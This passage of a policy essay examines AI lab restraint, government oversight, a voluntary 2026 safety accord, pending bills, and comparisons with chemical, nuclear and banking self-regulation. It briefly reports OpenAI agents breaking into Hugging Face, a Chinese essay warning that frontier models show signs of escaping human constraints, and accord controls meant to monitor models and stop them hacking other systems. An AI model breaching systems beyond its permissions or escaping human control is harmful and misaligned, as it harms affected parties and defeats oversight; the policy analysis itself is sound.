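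Election spending has followed a similar pattern. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes strict state rules. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The group chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which back candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

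In 2025 Brockman helped pay for a campaign against strict rules, and in November 2026 he co-wrote a memo calling for limits on superintelligence. These actions are consistent if he opposes state laws and wants a single national or international standard. If so, OpenAI should now be lobbying for that standard as hard as it lobbied against the states' proposals.

### Four explanations

Company leaders may be sincere but trapped, or they may have some other reason for calling for restraint while they carry on. Each explanation predicts something different:

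| Explanation | What companies would do if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| A real collective-action problem | Take cheap steps alone, keep expensive ones for when rivals must take them too, and support binding rules in private as well as in public |
| Marketing | Warn most loudly around launches and share sales, and give up nothing that customers or investors value |
| A wish to burden rivals | Ask for rules that they already meet and small firms can't afford, and resist rules that would slow the leaders |
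| Self-deception | Sincerely agree that restraint is necessary, but keep finding reasons why it should come later or apply to someone else |

**Collective action.** In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and asked for 60 to 90 days for everyone, which is close to what this explanation predicts. American competition law may add to the problem, because companies that agree to slow down together could look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of breaking this law may deter developers from cooperating even when the benefits are clear. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

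Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but leaders who fear a catastrophe much more than defeat are in something closer to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same. Such leaders should welcome compulsory audits, which would help show each company what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's resistance to state audits is therefore the hardest fact to explain this way, though a dislike of fifty different state laws could account for some of it.

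**Marketing.** A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising the product's power. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made its June appeal days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading to $98.85. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites these figures from Reuters.

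One morning's rise in the share price is weak evidence of motive, because many things move a share price. It does suggest that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much. The prospectus is better evidence, and it suggests that the warnings are not marketing. If talk of danger attracted investors, Anthropic would have emphasised it there, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing the danger down. Marketing also can't explain why 267 people signed the petition anonymously or why Coxon resigned. It may explain the timing and tone of some official statements, but not what staff believe.

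Anthropic may support regulation because it would burden rivals. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require the testing it already does. David Sacks makes a similar complaint on behalf of start-ups. The leaked draft bill fits this explanation, since it would have replaced state laws with federal rules that Anthropic had drafted.

The waiting period doesn't fit well with the idea that large companies support rules to burden small ones. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals has no frontier model to hold back, so the rule would fall almost entirely on Anthropic and a few companies like it. OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit either, because a large company with that aim would welcome expensive audits. Still, a rule can slow the leading developers and protect them from newcomers, and a company may want it for both reasons.

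**Self-deception.** In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares (writing as So8res) says company leaders excuse themselves by arguing that they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether this is a moral reason to build superintelligence, but he is confident that anyone who relies on it must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race necessary. Soares reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and said that Anthropic was not Coxon's main concern. Coxon rejected this account almost immediately.

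A standard for stopping that moves whenever the company gets near it would be a better sign of self-deception than evasion in an interview, which could also be ordinary public relations. In 2023 Amodei thought it was too early to slow down, and in 2026 he thinks a pause is infeasible. Apparently, he never thought in between that stopping was both useful and possible. His reasons may be right each time. The argument that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from is serious, and many safety researchers would now accept that they can learn far more from today's models.

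Amodei promises to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him, so an outsider cannot tell whether the promise is a real condition or a comforting thought. Before it starts training its next model in January, Anthropic could remove some of this doubt by publishing which test results would make it delay again.

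## Whether governments can be the safeguard

Company leaders who say they can't slow down alone are asking governments to slow everybody down at once. A national government has the legal authority to do that, and in a democracy voters can remove officials who use it badly. It is less clear whether officials are willing to restrain AI, know enough to do it well, and would persist once it became expensive.

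### What officials gain from speed

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. If he is right about China, racing is the best response in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. But his claim about China is a prediction, which Rendall and colleagues doubted a month later.

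Trump's own remarks weaken the argument. On 29 September he said that America was "leading by a lot", as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a large lead lets the front runner take precautions without losing. If Trump is right about the lead, the United States could delay for some months without falling behind, even if China never slowed down. He concluded instead that a country in the lead had no reason to do much with China. Between them, the two men have given reasons not to slow down whether China is close or far behind.

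Economic growth gives officials a second reason to favour speed. NPR reports that spending on data centres has sped up the economy and lifted share prices, encouraging wealthier Americans to spend more. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains are modest, but a fall in share prices would hurt a president at once, while nobody would notice a disaster that a slowdown had prevented. An AP-NORC poll published on 1 October found that only 17 percent of American adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, so backing a policy that might slow the economy was politically risky for him.

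Governments also buy AI for their armed forces. In February, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the government was asking for fewer safeguards than the company wanted. Candidates for office also have to consider campaign money. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect AI spending on the 2028 election to far exceed what companies and investors put into the 2026 midterms.

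Most voters want more caution. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred speed. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and a poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

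These polls measure what people favour, but officials care more about what would change people's votes. Many voters are also worried about the data centres going up near their homes, a more immediate concern than superintelligence. People in both parties oppose them, and Trump said on 29 September that company heads had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to cut energy costs. Officials can address that complaint without slowing AI development.

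### Nineteen days in June

The US government has shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

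This is strong evidence that the government can act, since officials needed no new law and acted under a president who opposes regulation, but it is weak evidence that the government can be held accountable for how it acts. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues asked the administration how it judges whether a model threatens national security. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a statement from Warner's office, called the government's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models haphazard. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

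Without a published standard, outsiders can't judge whether officials were right to stop the two models or to let them return. They also can't tell whether the Commerce Department acted for safety or to punish Anthropic, which had defied the Pentagon four months earlier. The two events may have been unrelated.

Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one. If the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, much of that danger arises inside the company before the company has anything to release.

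### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection, which the companies agreed to set up themselves:

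- internal controls, which should track what a model can do and how well it is aligned, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- internal monitoring of whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board that reviews the auditors' reports.

NPR notes that some companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, and that the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law later.

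*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump expected the companies to enforce it themselves. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that "they're really going to be policing each other", because their companies would be at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

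Companies are badly placed to police each other. OpenAI can't see what Google does internally, and the accord gives it no right to inspect. If it discovered a breach, it could complain in public but could not impose a penalty. The accord has nobody to enforce it, unlike the commitments that worked in Han and colleagues' models.

Trump gave a practical reason for relying on the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." But earlier that day he had promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, which suggests he wouldn't have wanted strict rules even if inspectors could have enforced them.

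The administration has since begun to set up oversight of the accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported a plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Bessent, who had said a month earlier that America can't pause, is now one of the officials overseeing the companies' safety promises. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

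On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the goals as nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

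A deadline makes a promise easier to check, and most companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 published the safety frameworks they had promised. The public will soon know whether each company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to learn whether the auditor is any good, because companies will choose their own auditors, and will do so before the deadline for the standards those auditors are supposed to apply.

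### What Congress has and hasn't done

On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Belmore (2026), citing Warner's office, reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Earlier that month, the Republican John Kennedy had sought unanimous consent for a bill to create an AI "kill switch", and the Senate blocked that too, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

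Because one objection is enough, these defeats are little evidence of how a majority would have voted. The Senate's leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their own AI bill.

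Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had himself been negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Those talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September, and Cruz said he was frustrated by the delay (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Among other proposals, Warner's July bill would require government testing before release, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and also wanted a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

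Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement in Congress partly to Trump's opposition. The pace of AI is another obstacle, and legislators who wait for the technology to stabilize could wait indefinitely. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

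Members of Congress have also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, with only one senator against (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan revived the idea in June 2026 and would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe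 models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

By early December, three bills would have let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call two of them, the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, the strongest yet. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main feature |
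|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compulsory safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what supporters of pacing want. It would let officials limit how quickly capabilities grow or the resources that go into new models. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

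Most of this would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, though the power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost at once. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would have until the middle of 2028 to comply, but Amodei worried in September 2026 about what AI agents might do within 6 to 12 months.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which gives such bills a better chance. Trump could still veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need many Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the other two bills have none. But another Republican, Representative Nathaniel Moran, has argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

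### States and courts

States have moved faster than the federal government. California and New York have laws on frontier AI, and Illinois legislators have passed a bill to make the largest models more transparent. State officials face different incentives from the president. They aren't responsible for competing with China, and few outside California have a frontier developer's taxes and jobs to protect. Their laws still matter nationally because a developer is unlikely to give up customers in a large state to avoid its rules.

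State officials can also use the courts. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Plaintiffs in a separate class action claim that the break-in violated a state computer fraud law, and that OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. If true, this would help show that the company could have foreseen the harm.

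These lawsuits are a good test of whether existing law can discipline AI developers, partly because the facts are unusually clear. OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken in, so nobody has to work out whose model did it. Most harm from AI will be harder to trace. If California wins, other companies may become more reluctant to disclose incidents, unless the penalty for not disclosing an incident is higher than the penalty for the incident itself.

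### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the most extensive law in force. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Companies with the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

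In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but the dates for general-purpose models stayed the same. Companies sometimes got little notice of what the rules meant. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, noted that the EU published transparency guidelines only five days before enforcement began.

Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, doubts that Europe will use its powers firmly. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they feared losing competitiveness, and officials now worry about American retaliation. The institute also notes that the code of practice, which explains how to comply, is non-binding and open to political pressure. The duties behind the code are binding, however, and a company that rejects the code must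 show another way that it meets them.

Britain is seeking an international agreement first. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the government's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

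Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. This is arguably a reasonable order, since few frontier developers are British and a national law would reach only part of the problem. But a government that waits for the G20 is again relying on others to act. Agreement would need both China and the United States, whose president rejects limits. Chatham House had already observed that Britain's government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

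China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

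The essay is more informative than a speech at a foreign summit because Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, and a government that wanted only to reassure foreigners would have little reason to alarm its own officials. It makes Bessent's certainty that the Chinese won't pause harder to defend. But the essay is not a policy, China has published no promise to slow down, and the essay does not indicate what China would demand in return.

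China and the United States would both find it hard to accept an AI treaty with inspections. Chatham House argues that China can't agree to let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. If neither country could verify that the other had slowed AI development, they would need a lot of trust in each other.

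During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries took a smaller step and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. RAND's cyberattack exercise suggested that a government's response depends heavily on whom it blames, so the channel could prevent a disaster by letting China quickly tell Washington that an attack was an accident. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and it wouldn't slow down either side.

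### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides the most systematic evidence of what specialists expect from governments. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous responses. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

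The experts rated 24 risks, each rating only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and again assuming that practical, cost-effective measures were taken against the risks.

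Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. They put the risk from governance failure between 14 and 17 percent.

With practical measures, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to about 7 percent. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities started higher, at 21.5 percent, and fell by less than half, to 12 percent. According to the study, larger drops may partly reflect higher starting points, but that can't explain why the estimate for competitive dynamics, which started lower, fell by as much. The experts seem to have thought that racing is easier to reduce than dangerous capabilities.

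They also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk and who was most exposed to it, on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the usual range of median ratings:

| Group | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | – |
| People affected by AI | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | Comparatively low | 2 |

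According to the study, in aviation and nuclear power the public is also more exposed to risk than the engineers are. But standards, enforcement and liability in those industries give the people responsible a reason to protect everyone else. For AI, such mechanisms are new or missing.

Developers and governments, the two groups the experts held most responsible, could also become less reliable at the same time. Competition gives developers a reason to press for looser rules, and governments that want their developers to win have a reason to agree. Expecting each group to make up for the other's failures works badly if the same pressure causes both to fail.

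The experts' probability estimates deserve less confidence than their ratings of responsibility. Specialists in a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79 percent of the experts lived in Europe or North America. They also answered before the events of 2026, so their views of governments don't account for the forced withdrawal in June or the accord.

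### Unable or unwilling

The study's single score for responsibility combined who has a duty to act, who is able to, and whose inaction lets the harm happen. We therefore can't tell from a high score for governments whether they fail because they can't act or because they don't want to. The two problems need different remedies. More staff and computing power would help an agency that can't evaluate a model, but would achieve little if its minister had already decided never to block one.

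Chatham House makes a strong case that regulators lack capacity. Most can't test frontier models independently and depend on what developers choose to share. They struggle to hire technical staff and often have no legal power to demand training data or test results. The EU allocated €1 billion to carrying out the AI Act. One industry estimate puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, which is more than the EU's entire allocation every day.

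The comparison overstates the gap, because a regulator doesn't have to build data centres to inspect what runs in them. A law could make developers provide the computing power for tests, and evaluators inside a company could use its systems. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, began in 2023 with £100 million over two years. That would be a trivial sum for a frontier developer, but it is enough to employ many scientists.

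Some rules also require little technical knowledge. To enforce Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, officials would need to know when a company finished training a model and when it began using it for research. That would take honest records and penalties for lying, but officials would not have to understand why the model behaves as it does. Judging whether a company's safety case for a superhuman system is sound would be much harder, and perhaps nobody can do it reliably now. Lack of technical capacity is therefore a poor explanation for why governments have not required the wait, although it is a good one for why they have not judged safety cases.

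In the United States, lack of will looks like the bigger obstacle. Even if officials understood every model perfectly, Bessent's argument about China would still apply, and Trump would still oppose limits on growth. Europe has shown more will by passing a law with large fines, so its shortage of staff and limited influence over American developers matter more. Britain has a capable testing institute but has put off a law that would give testing legal force.

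China's government could probably stop a domestic developer more easily than any of the others could, since its companies can't fight it in court or fund its opponents at elections. For the same reason, nobody outside the party could make it explain a decision or reverse a bad one.

The two problems also make each other worse. Officials who don't want to regulate have little reason to pay for expertise, and can then cite their lack of expertise as a reason for leaving the job to companies. As Trump remarked, it is hard to get into the models, but his administration could reduce that difficulty if it chose to.

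### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House concludes that a lasting system of international governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when inaction clearly hurts politicians more than cooperation would. Until then, the leading countries want an advantage, other countries want access to the technology, and international bodies can't force any of them to comply. Sen. Mark Warner similarly warned that he had learned from years of overseeing American intelligence agencies that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognise a threat but don't act until after a crisis (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).

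Others take nearly the opposite view and think AI researchers underestimate the state. Many researchers talk as if companies alone will decide how AI turns out, and some join a developer they trust to help it win. But winning would not be enough, because another developer could release a dangerous system a month later. The winner would have to stop everyone else in the world from building one, which it could do only by gaining power over every government. Governments have armies, police and control of the electricity supply, and they are unlikely to let a company acquire that kind of power.

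The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the government didn't need a public disaster to use its power. This supports the view that researchers underestimate that power. But the intervention lasted 19 days and left no published standard, so it doesn't refute Chatham House's claim, which is about lasting governance.

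The break-in was a small crisis. Within ten weeks of OpenAI disclosing it, the companies and the president had signed a voluntary accord, and by December legislators had proposed much stronger bills. A larger crisis might have led to a law. The accord may also have reduced the pressure for a law, because politicians could say they had acted.

Relying on a crisis is dangerous even if Chatham House is right about the politics. The crisis would have to be bad enough to change minds, but mild enough that governments could still respond. People would also have to agree on what caused it. Chatham House itself argues that countries increasingly can't agree on basic facts, so a disaster could lead to accusations instead of a treaty. And if control is lost gradually, there might never be a sudden crisis to prompt a response.

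Even if a government takes control of AI, it may not slow it down. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to run its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted it to do so in order to win. Officials who share Bessent's view of China could take over a developer and order it to go faster.

Legislators who don't want a crisis can still prepare for one by debating, in a calm year, who tests a model, who may stop it and how a company can appeal. A law drafted in a panic might give officials sweeping powers with few limits. If a serious AI accident happened in 2027, Congress would have three bills to work from. The SAFE AI Act's halt orders could be available almost immediately, but under the current draft most of its other measures would still be 18 months away.

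## Self-regulation and outside regulation in other industries

Several industries have already had the kind of crisis that might push legislators to act on AI. Chemical companies and nuclear plant operators set up schemes to police themselves after disasters. Banks crashed in 2008 despite having government examiners in their offices and private firms rating their products. Biologists limited a new kind of experiment before it had harmed anyone.

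### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

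The code required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could do so by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in their offices. They assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. When King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the code worked, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

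The researchers used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

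Member companies were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study also did not measure accidents, which had caused much of the damage to the industry's reputation.

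King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection. A member accused of negligence could point to the code, and outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all had signed the same promises. Pollution harms a factory's neighbours directly, but it harms the company only if the public finds out and blames the industry. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving the industry's image without improving its factories.

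The programme later became stricter. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Basta, writing in a trade magazine, later described compliance and auditing as mandatory. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in the improvement. If so, public data helped to improve a weak scheme, but only after it had run for about a decade.

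### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, but the accident frightened the public and the industry. That year the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends experienced people, many from other plants, to inspect each member. Ellis, a former head of the institute, credits its success partly to tough language, numerical grades and the personal involvement of chief executives, who attend inspection debriefings. Rees drew on more than 100 interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes safety before the accident as appalling and the change after it as extraordinary.

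The book's title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. American law also makes all reactor owners contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the insurance on that reactor. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the government's, offers INPO as proof that an industry can regulate itself. But Congress created the shared liability, and Devanney also says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which leaves companies little choice about joining.

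INPO also had the backing of a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners or shut the plants down. King and Lenox note that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, INPO had no legal authority over its members and the industry did not intend it to replace the NRC. INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

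The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of what peer pressure can do alone. INPO, the industry's own oversight body, criticised the plant for years, with little effect on the company's leaders. In March 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the president and chairman left in 1988.

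Unlike King and Lenox, Rees had no non-members to compare, because every American nuclear operator joined INPO. The NRC also tightened its own rules in the same years, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which may encourage frankness but prevents the public from judging its work. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

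The combination did not always work, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have found the damage.

Officials who wanted to copy INPO have generally seen it as a supplement to a regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil companies. The commission's co-chairman said the new body would add to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

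### Banking: supervisors who did not act

Washington Mutual, a bank with $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008. Examiners at its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Each year the bank promised to improve, and the office took no enforcement action until 2008.

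*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) describes what a Senate inquiry found in the records of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated Washington Mutual. The bank's fees paid for 12 to 15 percent of the office's budget, and the office's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". One examiner wrote that it was hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging" while the bank had not suffered real losses. The office also refused for months to give an examiner from another agency a desk at the bank.

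The bank's managers calculated that new guidance on risky mortgages would cut their lending by 33 percent, and the chief risk officer argued for waiting until they had to comply. They planned to sell many of the risky loans, so other people would bear much of any loss on them.

Another agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had kept examiners permanently on site at the largest national banks since the 1990s. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* explains that the OCC wanted to watch managers closely, but many people came to see the arrangement as a cause of regulatory capture. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crash, concluded that regulators could have restrained Citigroup, one of these banks, and did not. More generally, it found that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they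 chose not to use it".

In 2013 the agency invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose big banks had come through the crisis well, to review its work. The reviewers warned in their report (OCC, 2013) that examiners who spent many years at one bank could "get stale" and become too familiar with its managers. These examiners also had little idea how other banks handled the same risks, so they might assume that their own bank's controls were adequate. Some American banks had more than 100 dedicated examiners, while some foreign supervisors managed with fewer than 10. The reviewers knew of no evidence that effectiveness kept rising in proportion to the number of examiners.

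The peer reviewers recommended moving most examiners out of the banks and rotating them. In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC agreed to rotate large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks. A few years later, GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* made nine recommendations for reducing the risk of capture, but the OCC agreed with only one and disagreed with five.

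Three members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected as too simplistic the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis, according to RTTNews' *Commission Cites "Widespread" Regulatory Failure As Cause Of Financial Crisis*. The case of Washington Mutual partly supports their view, because more rules would have achieved little while the bank's regulator was not enforcing the ones it already had.

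### Banking: raters who needed the business

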